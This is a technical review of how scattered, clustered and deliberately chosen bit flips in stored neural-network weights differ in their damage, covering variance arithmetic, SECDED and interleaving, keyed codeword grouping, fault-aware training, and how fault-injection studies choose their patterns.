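Suppose that two faults each flip 16 bits in a network's weights, one in a tight group and the other all over the memory. Simple arithmetic shows a good deal about how their effects should differ. The estimate used earlier for a single flip extends to m flips by addition:

change in loss ≈ g_1 Δw_1 + g_2 Δw_2 + … + g_m Δw_m

Here g_i is the gradient for the i-th flipped weight and Δw_i is the change in its value. Each product estimates the damage from one flip. Guo and colleagues rank candidate flips by a score built from the same two quantities.

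### The average stays the same but the spread grows

If every weight is equally likely to be hit, each flip does the same average damage, μ, whether or not its neighbours flip too. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other, so m flips do mμ damage on average in any arrangement.

The variance, which measures how widely trials differ from the average, does depend on the arrangement. Let σ² be the variance for one flip, and let r be the correlation between the damages of two flips in the same trial. If two flips always do equal damage, r is 1. If one gives no information about the other, r is 0. The total has m terms for single flips and m(m − 1) terms for pairs, counting each pair in both orders:

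variance = mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r]

For flips scattered at random over a large network, r is practically 0, so clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r relative to scattering. This increases the variance only if neighbouring weights tend to be alike. If sensitive weights were placed at random in memory, r would also be 0 inside a cluster, and clustering would not change the variance.

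Suppose a layer has a million INT8 weights, of which 1% are sensitive. The sensitive weights form 625 aligned blocks of 16, each starting at a multiple of 16. A fault flips the top bit of 16 different weights. Each sensitive weight it hits adds one unit of damage, and the others add nothing. A clustered fault hits all 16 weights in one aligned block, while a scattered fault hits 16 weights at random.

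| Sensitive weights hit | Scattered flips | Clustered flips |
|---|---|---|
| Average per trial | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| At least one | 14.9% of trials | 1% of trials |
| At least two | 1.1% | 1% |
| At least three | 0.05% | 1% |

The probability that all 16 scattered flips miss is 0.99^16, or 85.1%, so the probability of at least one hit is 14.9%. The clustered flips either all hit or all miss, so r is 1 and the variance is 16 times as large.

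Whether scattered or clustered faults are worse depends on how many hits the network can withstand. Scattered faults ruin the network about 15 times as often as clustered faults if one hit is enough, but clustered faults ruin it about 20 times as often as scattered ones if it takes three. Reporting only the average number of hits would hide both differences.

The aligned blocks make this example as extreme as possible. If the cluster could start at any weight, it would usually straddle two blocks. The average r over all pairs would then be about 0.65, and the variance would be 10.7 times that of scattered flips.

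Real networks seem to have some grouping of this kind. In *SANAI*, a proposal for protecting stored weights, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) scored the sensitivity of every weight in a ResNet-18 that classifies small colour photographs. The most sensitive 1% were in layers that hold 24.8% of the weights. If they were spread evenly through those layers, r for two weights in the same layer would be only about 0.03, and putting 16 flips in one layer would raise the variance by less than half. But they are probably spread unevenly, since a search for 500 damaging flips in this network selected nearly every weight in one group of 24 neighbours near the input. Close neighbours can therefore be much more alike in sensitivity than the layer figures suggest, at least in some places.

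An attacker who knows which weights are sensitive can hit 16 of them every time, 100 times as many as either accidental pattern hits on average. As long as the total damage is the sum of the damage from each flip, it is the same whether those 16 weights are in one block or spread across 16 blocks.

### When the damages do not add

The equal averages in the example depend on the second hit doing as much harm as the first. If a network loses everything at the first hit, the other 15 flips in a cluster do no further harm. The average loss is then 14.9% of the maximum for scattered flips and 1% for clustered ones.

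Something similar can happen inside one neuron, a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) analysed how errors pass through these functions. Suppose a ReLU neuron should output 2, and each flip lowers its sum by 5. The first flip takes the output to 0, and further flips change nothing. Sixteen such flips would therefore remove 2 units of output if they all hit this neuron, but 32 if they each hit a different neuron like it. Flips that raise the sum have no such limit, because ReLU passes positive errors on in full. A step function, which outputs only 0 or 1, limits errors in both directions.

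Flips that feed the same neuron can also reinforce or cancel each other. If 16 flips each raise the same neuron's sum by 1, its error is 16 and its squared error is 256. If those flips are spread across 16 neurons, the squared errors add up to 16. If they all feed one neuron but half raise its sum by 1 and half lower it by 1, its error is 0. So when the harm depends on the squared error, clustering can raise or lower the average damage.

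The estimate is also unreliable for very large changes in a weight, such as those from flips in the highest exponent bit. Guo and colleagues avoided such changes by keeping each changed weight within its layer's range, as SBFA did. Without this limit, one flip may do so much harm that where the other 15 fall hardly matters.

A flip in a shared number has a similar effect. Bacellar and colleagues point out that all the weights in a quantized layer may share a scale and a zero-point, the integer that stands for zero. One wrong bit in either then changes every weight in the layer. If the scale takes 32 bits and the zero-point takes 8, in a layer of a million INT8 weights, a random flip has about a five-in-a-million chance of hitting either one.

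Experiments that disable parts of language models don't flip bits, but they give some idea of how often the effects of separate damage add up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed 11 related attention heads (units that move information between words) from GPT-2 as it completed sentences with a name. The joint effect was 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 predicted by adding the separate effects, because some of the heads act as backups for others. For a random set of 11 heads, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects.

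*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found a milder departure from additivity, in the other direction. In three small language models, groups of selected neurons had about 80% of the effect predicted by adding the neurons' individual effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs clearly departed from additivity.

The strong interaction in GPT-2 came from the heads' related functions. A head and its backup don't have to be near each other in memory, so a few well-chosen scattered faults might interact more strongly than a compact cluster of random ones.

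### Fan-in and depth

A neuron's fan-in is its number of inputs. Bacellar and colleagues calculated how the error in its sum grows with fan-in when each stored bit flips independently with probability p. For INT8 weights w_i, read as integers, and inputs x_i:

expected squared error = p(1 − p) × 21,845 × Σx_i² + p² × (Σx_i(1 + 2w_i))²

The number 21,845 is the sum of the squared values of the eight bits, and the top bit alone accounts for 75% of it. The first term comes from random variation in the flips and grows in proportion to the fan-in n. The second comes from their average shift in one direction and can grow with n². The formula assumes scattered faults, and the paper notes that clustered faults would add covariance terms. These are the same kind of pair terms that produced r above.

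The n² term is tiny at low error rates, even in wide networks. With 1,024 inputs all equal to 1, weights that average zero and p at 1 in 100,000, the first term is about 224 and the n² term is about 0.0001.

Bacellar and colleagues nevertheless attribute the result of their width test to the n² term. At the same error rate, an FP32 network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy on handwritten digits, while one with 64 remained robust. The simpler explanation is that the wide network had more flips. Assuming the usual 784 input pixels and ten classes, the wide network stores about 26 million weight bits and the narrow one 1.6 million, so they would suffer about 260 and 16 flips per trial, respectively. About eight flips per trial would hit a highest exponent bit in the wide network, compared with one every two trials in the narrow network. The test fixed the error rate, not the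 number of flips, so it cannot show the effect of width alone.

For depth, the paper uses a simple model in which each layer multiplies the squared error from the previous layer by λ² and adds a new error ν:

E_L = λ²E_(L−1) + ν

After ten layers, the total is just under 2ν if λ² is ½, 10ν if it is 1, and 1,023ν if it is 2. In the paper's tests, networks with more layers were less robust, but extra layers also add bits, so extra flips may again explain part of that effect.

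In the depth model with ten layers and λ² = 2, a flip in the first layer adds 512 times as much squared error to the output as one in the last. If the flips' errors add, 16 flips in one randomly chosen layer contribute between 16 and 8,192 units, where one unit is the squared error from a last-layer flip. Sixteen flips in independently chosen layers have the same average, about 1,637 units, but rarely come near either extreme. Because damage in this model depends on the layer, flips in the same layer do similar damage even if they are far apart within it. Real networks do not amplify errors this evenly, especially those with shortcuts or normalization.

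### SECDED and interleaving

The calculations so far assume that every flip reaches the network. Suppose instead that the memory has SECDED on 64-bit words. Each word holds eight INT8 weights, so the million weights in the example fill 125,000 words.

Sixteen flips form 120 pairs. If they are scattered over different weights, each pair has about a 7 in a million chance of sharing a word, so two flips share one in roughly 0.1% of trials. In the other trials, SECDED corrects every flip. The clustered fault puts eight wrong bits in each of two words, more than SECDED can correct.

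After correction, scattered flips leave an average of about 0.00002 sensitive hits per trial, compared with 0.16 for clustered flips if the computer uses the faulty words. The hardware often detects an error it cannot correct, and the system can then stop or reload the weights instead.

Graphics processors often use longer codewords. According to *RangeGuard*, modern GPUs have 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, so one codeword covers 32 INT8 weights. All 16 clustered flips would then be in one codeword, and two scattered flips would share a codeword in about 0.4% of trials.

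The 16 check bits can produce 65,536 different results. A SECDED code assigns 272 of them to single-bit errors, one for each bit in the codeword, and flags most of the others as errors it cannot correct. Larger errors look like single-bit errors only about 0.4% of the time.

Manufacturers can instead use the same 16 bits for a code that repairs any damage within one byte. This code needs 8,670 of the results for corrections (255 possible errors in each of 34 bytes), so it detects only about 86.8% of errors that affect several bytes. It would repair eight flips inside one INT8 weight, which SECDED could not, but not 16 flips in 16 different weights. The harm from a cluster therefore depends on whether it fits inside the unit that the code can repair.

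With 16-way interleaving, 16 adjacent cells hold one bit from each of 16 words, and the next cell holds another bit of the first word. A run of 16 wrong cells therefore leaves one wrong bit in each word, and SECDED corrects them all. A run of 17 leaves two wrong bits in one word, which SECDED cannot correct. Most particle strikes in the radiation tests described earlier flipped far fewer than 17 cells, although some accidental errors were much larger.

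Interleaving also reduces the variance, even without error correction. If the 16 words are consecutive in the example layer, a run of 16 cells hits every eighth weight and puts two flips in each of eight blocks. At least one sensitive block is then hit in 7.7% of trials, and the variance is twice that of scattered flips instead of 16 times.

### Why error correction changes an attacker's best pattern

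Interleaving works against particle strikes because they disturb neighboring cells, which interleaving places in different words. An attacker who can choose which cells to flip can ignore their distance on the chip and consider only how they are grouped into words. Two flips in the same word cannot be corrected by SECDED, and three or more may also go undetected. SECDED would correct 16 flips in 16 different words, but it could not correct any of them if they were arranged as pairs in eight words. Error correction therefore gives a reason to concentrate flips even to an attacker who would otherwise have none. This is hard to do with Rowhammer, since even the most vulnerable graphics card in the last section rarely had two flippable cells in the same small word.

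A search for damaging bits can also concentrate its flips simply because sensitive weights are close together. Rahaman and colleagues designed SANAI to break up such groups. It calculates check bits for the most important bits of the most sensitive layers and hides those check bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers, so it needs no extra memory. A secret key controls how the check bits are hidden and which weights share a codeword. The lighter of SANAI's two main codes protects the top four bits of 24 weights and corrects up to four wrong bits.

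The team compared two ways of grouping the weights in the ResNet-18 for small photographs. One put neighbouring weights in the same codeword, and the other shuffled them with the key. The flipped bits were identical in both:

| Flips | Grouping | Codewords beyond repair | Most flips in one codeword | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Adjacent | 3 | 12 | 66.0% |
| 100 | Keyed | 0 | 2 | 95.1% |
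| 500 | Adjacent | 22 | 14 | 10.1% |
| 500 | Keyed | 0 | 3 | 94.9% |

This comparison is unusually well controlled, because the network, the number of flips and the damage each flip would do are all the same, and only the grouping of flips into codewords differs.

In four tests with 500 flips, the paper reports the same accuracy, to two decimal places, for adjacent grouping as for no protection. In one of them the accuracy is 35.00%, well above guessing. Adjacent grouping should still have repaired every codeword with four or fewer flips, so an exact match is unlikely unless those flips made no difference. The accuracy for adjacent grouping may not have been measured separately in these tests. The counts of failed codewords do not depend on these accuracy figures.

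### How far the keyed shuffle helps

Rahaman and colleagues explain the effect with an example of 1,000 codewords. If the attacker knows that neighbours share a codeword, five flips are enough to defeat a codeword. If the key is secret, the flips fall into codewords at random, and they estimate that the attacker needs about 400 flips before any codeword fails. This estimate is cautious, because if flips land independently at random, the chance that some codeword has five or more is about 6% after 400 flips and reaches 50% at about 680.

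The shuffle stays within each layer, however, so flips in a small layer have less room to spread out. The first layer of the standard ResNet-18 for small photographs has 1,728 weights, or 72 codewords. About 90 random flips in that layer would give an even chance of a failure. The team found a few remaining failures in two compact networks, all in the final layer, where the search had concentrated its flips.

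Correcting the protected weights may also not be enough. A ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes was tested with 10% of its weights protected:

| Flips | Accuracy, adjacent grouping | Accuracy, keyed grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| 250 | 0% | 50.6% |
| 500 | 0% | 1.5% |

Keyed grouping repaired every codeword at every step, so the losses in the last column come from flips in the unprotected 90%. For ResNet-50 on the same task, the paper reports five codewords with more than four errors but a maximum of two errors in any codeword, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

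For language models, the team used a stronger code that covers 12 weights and corrects up to 12 wrong bits. An attacker who flips only the top bit of each weight cannot overload a codeword, however the flips are arranged. Overloading it would require flipping a second bit in at least one weight. Without protection, 26 flips raised the perplexity of Qwen2-0.5B from about 18 to 11,935. With adjacent grouping, an attacker who knew the layout needed about 600 flips to do similar damage. With keyed grouping, even 1,300 flips by an attacker without the key had no effect.

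If the attacker has the key, the advantage of shuffling is doubtful. Rahaman and colleagues say that each flip then does less damage than under adjacent grouping. This was true for Qwen2-0.5B at 650 flips, where perplexity was 1,170 with keyed grouping and 37,635 with adjacent grouping. But at 1,300 flips it was 312,778 with keyed grouping and 93,819 with adjacent grouping. On Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker with the key did more damage under keyed grouping than under adjacent grouping at all four budgets for which the paper gives both results. The protection therefore seems to come from keeping the key secret rather than from the shuffled arrangement itself.

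Most of these tests also assume that the layers holding the hidden check bits have no faults. That is plausible for a local accident elsewhere in memory, but less so for an attack or for errors spread over the whole chip. When the team flipped 12% of bits in every layer of the ResNet-18 for small photographs, accuracy was 89.3% with the check bits placed by the key, 78.8% with the check bits stored in sequence, and 10.8% without protection.

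## Experiments with scattered, clustered and chosen flips

If the damage from separate flips simply adds up, clustering them should make the harm more variable without changing its average. In principle, this is easy to test by flipping the same number of bits in one network, close together in some trials and far apart in others. Most published experiments also change something else, usually the number of flips or how they were chosen, so isolating the effect of arrangement takes some care.

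### Two or three flips in one weight

Huang and colleagues tested about the smallest cluster possible, two flipped bits in a single float16 weight of Phi-3.5-mini. Without faults, the model averages 65.54% across 13 tasks. One random flip while the model processed the prompt lowered the average by 1.57 points, to 63.97%. Two random flips in the same weight lowered it by 3.62 points, to 61.92%, a little more than double the loss from one flip.

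This doesn't show whether closeness matters, because the number of flips changed along with their arrangement. Huang and colleagues didn't test two flips in two different weights, and they left flips that span several memory words to future work. If the damage from each flip simply added up, two flips in different weights would cause a loss of about 3.14 points, half a point less than two flips in the same weight. The averages come without margins of error, so that difference could be noise.

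The missing test would probably have given a similar result. Flipping two different random bits in one weight hits bit 14, the most harmful one, in 12.5% of trials, while flipping one random bit in each of two weights hits bit 14 at least once in 12.1%. Flips in the same weight can also partly cancel. Flipping bit 14 alone in the weight 0.0625 from the earlier table gives 4,096, but flipping bits 13 and 14 together gives only 16.

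Mubarik and colleagues flipped one, two or three adjacent bits in float16 and BF16 values and looked for the "safe" range, the low-order bits that can be wrong without noticeable harm. Each extra flipped bit shrank this range by at most one bit, and only when the burst crossed the range's upper edge. Suppose bits 0 to 10 are safe for single flips. A three-bit burst starting at bit 8 ends at bit 10 and is harmless, but one starting at bit 9 reaches bit 11. The range of safe starting points is then two bits shorter, as it would be if only the highest flipped bit mattered. Here too, larger clusters contained more flips.

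The location of a flip can matter more than whether another flip is next to it. Huang and colleagues also flipped single bits in Phi's KV cache while the model answered science questions. Accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8 and 73.33% with faults in layer 9, compared with 85.20% without faults. Several flips confined to one layer's cache could therefore be mild or severe depending on the layer, and this kind of grouping raises the variance in the formula from the last section.

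### Random flips over the whole network

Many fault experiments flip bits at random across all the weights, at a stated rate. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this to language models at bit error rates from one in a trillion to one in 10,000, with ten trials per setting. They tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics questions, and coding models of roughly similar size on writing programs.

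At low rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, the mathematics models began to mix languages or stop early, and eventually produced meaningless strings of word fragments. The coding models changed more abruptly. Faulty reasoning dominated up to a rate of one in a billion, and above that rate all the corrupted outputs were meaningless strings.

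If each weight takes 16 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters has 128 billion weight bits. At a flip rate of one in a trillion, a trial has 0.13 flips on average, and there is about a 28% chance that all ten trials have none. Some of the faulty reasoning at the lowest rates may therefore be mistakes the models would have made without any flips. At one in a billion, a trial has 128 flips on average, and about eight of them hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, which may explain why the coding models collapsed just above that rate.

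The same fault rate also produces more flips in larger parts of a model. When Wen and colleagues injected faults into one component at a time, answers degraded fastest with faults in the attention layers and the MLP layers (the blocks that process each word separately), and slowest with faults in the table of word embeddings. But the MLP layers typically hold over 60% of the parameters, so they received many more flips. The embedding table has one row per word fragment, and the model reads only the rows for fragments that occur in the text, so most flips there probably had no effect. Because the experiment compares components at the same fault rate, it doesn't show which are most sensitive to a given number of flips.

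*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) tests fixed numbers of random flips instead, from 1 to 2,000, with 150 repeats of each. The networks label every part of an image, and one version had gone through pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. The unpruned network lost about as much accuracy as a network in an earlier study did from random flips. The pruned one lost about as much as the earlier network did from flips in sensitive parameters, probably because pruning leaves fewer unimportant weights for a random flip to hit. The gap between random and chosen flips may therefore depend on what share of a network's weights is unimportant.

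### Bursts of random length

Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated clusters of varying size. They used six small INT8 networks, with about 18,000 to 70,000 parameters, that predict a number such as a house price or the remaining life of a jet engine. Each simulated strike starts at a random bit in the stored parameters and flips m bits in a row. The length m follows a power law with a maximum of 256:

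P(m) = m^−2.2 / 1.49

The average length is 2.65 bits, but the rare long bursts account for a large part of the flips:

| Bits flipped by one strike | Share of strikes | Share of all flipped bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.1% | 25.4% |
| 2 or more | 32.9% | 74.6% |
| 8 or more | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| 32 or more | 0.82% | 21.8% |
| 128 or more | 0.09% | 6.3% |

Ma and Bloom chose the exponent 2.2 so that about a third of strikes flip more than one bit, a share between the values that Ibe and colleagues simulated for 45 nm and 32 nm SRAM. A realistic share of bursts does not ensure realistic burst lengths. About 16% of the flipped bits come from bursts longer than 52 bits, the largest event in the 32 nm simulation described earlier. Real clusters also spread in two dimensions, and interleaving would keep many of them from reaching the weights as bursts.

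The study mainly tested a repair method. Training pushes each row of weights towards a smooth pattern that up to 32 fixed cosine waves can describe. When the network runs, the program rebuilds each row from those waves and compares the result with the stored weights. If a few weights differ sharply, the program treats them as corrupted and re-estimates them from the others. It applies the same check to the sums that each layer computes.

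The next table shows how much longer than an unprotected network each method could go between reloads of the weights, for three limits on the rise in prediction error. The figures are medians over the six networks:

| Permitted rise in error | SECDED | Repair method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 times | 2.04 times |
| 10% | 1.43 times | 2.06 times |
| 50% | 1.07 times | 1.96 times |

In Ma and Bloom's model, the number of separate strikes in each memory word increases as damage accumulates, but multi-bit bursts remain a third of all strikes. They nonetheless attribute the decline of SECDED to bursts, which they say become dominant. On one synthetic benchmark, the error with SECDED had risen by 5% when about 0.6% of the bits were wrong, or 0.38 per 64-bit word. Even if every flip were independent, nearly 6% of words would then have two or more wrong bits. By the 50% limit on a particle-physics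 task, there were about six wrong bits per word, and SECDED did slightly worse than no protection. Its failed corrections can add more wrong bits.

The frequency of bursts still affected the comparison in the same paper's sensitivity tests. With a 5% limit, the repair method lasted only 0.75 times as long as SECDED when 10% of strikes flipped several bits, 1.16 times as long at the assumed 33%, and 1.31 times as long at 40%. (The 1.16 is probably the median of the six networks' own ratios, since dividing 2.04 by 1.62 would give 1.26.) The ratio stayed between 1.12 and 1.16 when the maximum burst length was varied over a 32-fold range, so the doubtful long bursts have little effect on this result.

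The choice of interleaving probably matters more. Ma and Bloom interleaved four words, which protects against bursts of at most four bits, and about 9% of their bursts are longer. With 16-way interleaving, the most designers typically use, only about 2% would be too long. They acknowledge that their bursts are harsher on interleaved SECDED than physical clusters would be.

These results apply to memory that goes a long time without repair. In low Earth orbit, the unprotected network that predicts boiling in reactor cooling would take about 1.7 years to reach the 5% limit, and the repaired one about 6 years. The 6-year figure overstates the method's benefit, because the repaired network's error was already 11.8% higher than the unprotected one's before any fault. Over 10,000 hours on an airliner, only about four bits in 10 million would flip, and Ma and Bloom say the method isn't worth using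 there.

### Training on one pattern and meeting another

Researchers also train networks with simulated faults to make them tolerant, and the results show whether tolerance of one pattern carries over to others. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) did much of the early work in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*. They studied the recurring errors from low supply voltage described earlier. A designer could map these errors for each chip and train a network to tolerate them.

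The experiment used an 8-bit image classifier with 5.5 million weights that sorts small photographs into ten classes. An ordinary network misclassified about 4.3% of images without faults. A network trained on a single fixed error map, with 2.5% of bits wrong, misclassified 7.87% on that same map. Raising the voltage cut the bit error rate to 1%, but the network then misclassified 14.14% of images, even though all the remaining errors had been present in training. It had apparently learned to rely on the errors that disappeared.

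The error was much higher on other maps. A second version, trained on the fixed map with a limit on the size of the weights, misclassified 7.41% of images on that map and 61.59% on random maps with the same flip rate.

Stutz and colleagues therefore drew new random errors at every training step. They tested the networks on 50 simulated chips, which *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes in more detail. Each bit on a simulated chip has a fixed random number between 0 and 1, and the bit is wrong if that number is no higher than the error rate. A chip's errors at a low rate are therefore always a subset of its errors at a higher one. The shares of misclassified images were:

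| Training | No errors | 1% of bits wrong | 1.5% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.32% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| One weight limit for all layers | 4.82% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| The same, with random errors | 4.90% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
| A separate limit for each layer | 4.96% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| The same, with random errors | 4.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

Most of the improvement came from limiting the weights. The errors shrink in proportion to the weights, so smaller errors don't fully explain the improvement. Stutz and colleagues argue that a network with limited weights has to spread its evidence over more of them to reach a confident answer, so each one matters less. They support this by training a network to be less confident, which should weaken the effect. The share of misclassified images at a 1% error rate rose from 13.08% to 29.40%.

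Training on random weight errors did not protect the network against errors in the input images. With 0.1% of the input bits wrong, the network trained this way misclassified 11.3% of images, slightly more than the 10.8% for a network trained without errors. Training with errors in both the weights and the inputs lowered the rate to 7.7%.

Later studies have applied the same idea to radiation. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, flipped random single bits in two 8-bit image classifiers but did not model the clusters of flips that one particle can cause. After training on such faults, a small digit-reading network withstood over 50% more flips before losing 1% accuracy, and the larger MobileNetV2 withstood three times as many. Both figures assume that hardware protects the 32-bit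 values, such as running sums, where flips caused errors too large for stable training. Each network also trained with the same number of flips it faced in the test, an advantage it would not have in use.

Ma and Bloom deliberately trained networks on different faults from those used in the tests. During training, they set a continuous block of each layer's weights to zero or reversed its signs. They then tested the networks with bursts of real bit flips. When they trained on the same bursts as in the tests, at similar severity, the average extra error changed by only 3.3%. The exact form of the training faults seems to matter far less than whether their positions keep changing. However, all these networks also used the repair method, and both kinds of training fault were clustered. None of these studies trained one network on scattered flips and another on bursts and then tested each on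 both.

Networks trained and run with the repair had 13.7% less extra error than networks that had ordinary fault-aware training and no repair. The headline figure of 23.4% overstates what the repair adds to such training, because it is the average reduction from switching the repair on in networks that had trained to depend on it. Ma and Bloom name the method of Stutz and colleagues as the closest earlier form of fault-aware training, but they did not test it.

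### Chosen flips in the same networks

Stutz and colleagues also attacked their networks with chosen flips, up to a fixed number and at most one per weight. The table gives the share of images misclassified under the worst of 80 attack attempts, where guessing gives 90%:

| Training | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
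| Limited weights | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Limited weights and random errors | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Limited weights and chosen errors | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

Training on random errors gave nearly as much protection as training on chosen ones. Stutz and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the large number of random errors explains it. At a rate of 2%, about 880,000 bits flip in this network, including about 110,000 top bits.

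The protection still has narrow limits. A similarly trained network misclassified only 9.37% of images with the error map of a real chip, at a rate that corresponds to about 1.2 million wrong bits. With 640 chosen flips, 80.36% of images were misclassified. The first figure is an average and the second is the worst of many attempts, but that can hardly explain why roughly 2,000 times as many flips did far less damage.

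The same attacks can be compared at an equal count of 320 flips. In the network with limited weights, the best search over the whole network reached 35.20%, a search confined to the first layer reached 60.76%, and one confined to the last layer reached 35.86%. The whole-network search, like Guo and colleagues' searches, can miss a better set of flips, so these results do not show that crowding the flips into one layer made them more harmful. Which layer was most fragile also depended on training. In the network trained on chosen errors, attacks on the first layer reached only 12.33%, while attacks on the last reached 26.22%.

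The choice between group normalization and batch normalization, two common ways of rescaling values inside a network, made a larger difference than any of these. When the team ran the Bit-Flip Attack with 160 flips, a network with limited weights misclassified 14.84% of images if it used group normalization and 89.48% if it used batch normalization.

### The same number of flips in different arrangements

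A brief literature search found no experiment that compares equal numbers of clustered and scattered random bit flips in an ordinary unprotected network. The comparison of codeword groupings in the last section kept the flips in the same places and changed how error correction grouped them.

The closest test is in an appendix by Ma and Bloom. They used bursts of exactly 3, 24 or 64 bits and stored the weights either row by row or column by column. A 64-bit burst usually damages eight or nine weights that all feed the same neuron in the row layout, but each feed a different neuron in the column layout. Both layouts have the same number of flips and, on average, the same bit positions.

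Averaged over the six networks, the column layout had 1.00, 1.01 and 1.00 times as much extra error as the row layout for the three burst lengths. But with 64-bit bursts, the column layout had 24% less extra error in the jet-engine network and 16% more in the particle-physics one. These results may not apply to ordinary networks, because all six had the repair method, which works row by row and may handle the two layouts differently. The measure also includes levels of damage at which every network has already collapsed, where the arrangement can't matter.

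Ma and Bloom's tests with different shares of multi-bit bursts might have shown more directly whether longer bursts do more harm. They measure damage by the fraction of flipped bits, so if they recalculated the average burst length for each setting, longer bursts meant fewer strikes but the same expected number of flips. However, they report these results only as ratios between methods, without the separate results for unprotected networks that would answer the question.

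The real chips in the study by Stutz and colleagues offer some weaker evidence. One chip had errors scattered almost at random, and the other had errors lined up along columns of the memory:

| Chip | Bits wrong | Misclassified, one weight limit | Misclassified, limit per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 0.86% | 7.04% | 6.14% |
| Scattered errors | 2.75% | 9.37% | 7.58% |
| Errors along columns | 0.14% | 6.00% | 5.34% |
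| Errors along columns | 1.08% | 9.00% | 7.34% |

The rates differ, but a straight line between the two scattered results gives about 7.3% and 6.3% at a rate of 1.08%. The column errors did more harm than that, by 1.7 and 1.0 percentage points. The closeness of the errors may have little to do with this difference. If each memory row holds a whole number of weights, a column contains the same bit of many weights, so one bad column can corrupt many top bits. The errors on this chip were also mostly changes from 0 to 1, whereas the simulated errors used in training went in both directions.

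Bit position would complicate even a test with equal numbers of flips. Eight adjacent flips in an INT8 network always include exactly one top bit. Eight flips at random positions also include one on average, but they include none in 34% of trials and two or more in 26%. The burst is therefore more predictable in this respect, whereas a cluster that falls on weights of similar sensitivity is less predictable than scattered flips. An experiment comparing the two would mix these effects unless it moved the flips between weights while keeping their bit positions the same.

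## How studies choose an injection pattern

Most fault-injection studies pick one spatial pattern rather than comparing several. They use it to estimate how often accidents will cause failures, how much damage an attacker could do, or how well a protection method works. A pattern that suits one of these purposes can give a badly wrong estimate for another.

### Matching the pattern to the question

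The expected number of failures from accidents is a sum over the kinds of event that can occur:

failures per year = Σ (events of each kind per year) × (share of those events that cause a failure)

A test of this kind should therefore inject faults in realistic proportions. Suppose a memory has ten particle events a year. Two-thirds flip one bit and cause a failure 0.5% of the time, while one-third flip several bits and cause a failure 2% of the time. The expected failure rate is 10 × (⅔ × 0.005 + ⅓ × 0.02) = 0.1 a year. A test that treated every event as a single flip would give 0.05, half the true figure. A test that used flips chosen for maximum damage would be even more misleading, because accidents almost never produce such a set.

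To find the worst damage that a given number of bit flips can do, researchers have to search for the most harmful set, because random flips would understate the damage. Stutz and colleagues found that 640 chosen flips did far more damage than about 1.2 million errors in the pattern of a real chip. The search should cover only faults that the attacker's equipment can produce, because results from 16 freely chosen flips don't reliably predict the effect of an electromagnetic pulse that flips 200 bits its operator can't select.

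A test of a protection method needs both faults the method can handle and faults it can't. If a test never puts two flips in one word, SECDED corrects every error, and the test only confirms that the code works as designed. If the method is also meant to stop attacks, the simulated attacker needs to know how the method works, as in some of Rahaman and colleagues' tests of SANAI.

Five fault models cover most of the published experiments:

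| Fault model | Assumption | Suitable use | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random flip | One bit is wrong, and every bit is equally likely | Failure rate per single-cell event; comparing bit positions or number formats | Leaves out clusters and control faults |
| Independent flips at a bit error rate | Each bit flips with the same probability, whatever its neighbours do | Faults that build up from many separate events | Rarely puts two flips in one word at low rates, so error correction looks too good |
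| Contiguous burst | One event flips a run of neighbouring stored bits | Testing error correction and interleaving | Neighbours in the stored file may be far apart on the chip, and burst lengths are often guesses |
| Measured error map | The errors recorded on one chip will recur | Predicting how a network will behave on that chip | May not apply to another chip, voltage or parameter layout |
| Chosen set | The attacker knows the network and can flip any bit | Worst damage within a fault budget | Too severe if hardware can't produce the set, too mild if the search misses a worse one |

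### The reasons that studies give

Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per trial in most of their language-model experiments, although error correction in a GPU's main memory would often have repaired it. They justify this choice by noting that some GPUs and some on-chip stores lack full error correction, and that a single flip is the smallest disturbance that can show how an error spreads. These are good reasons for using single flips to study error propagation, but the results don't give a failure rate for a GPU with working SECDED, where single flips in protected memory are corrected and the faults that get through are larger.

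Geissler and colleagues chose fault locations at random with equal probability "to reflect the arbitrary occurrence of soft errors". This suits accidental faults, since particles strike at random. However, the paper describes the location as a layer, a kernel and a channel, which leaves open whether every layer or every weight had an equal chance. In the standard ResNet-50, the first layer has 9,408 weights and the largest convolutional layer about 2.36 million. A test that picked the layer first would hit each weight in the first layer about 250 times as often as each weight in the largest, whereas particles would hit them equally often.

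They also saved time by flipping only the sign and exponent bits, which are 9 of the 32 bits in each weight. Their figure of 1.8% wrong answers therefore overstates the error rate for a flip in a random bit. If flips in the other 23 bits are harmless, as their tests suggest, the rate for a random bit is 1.8% × 9/32, or about 0.5%.

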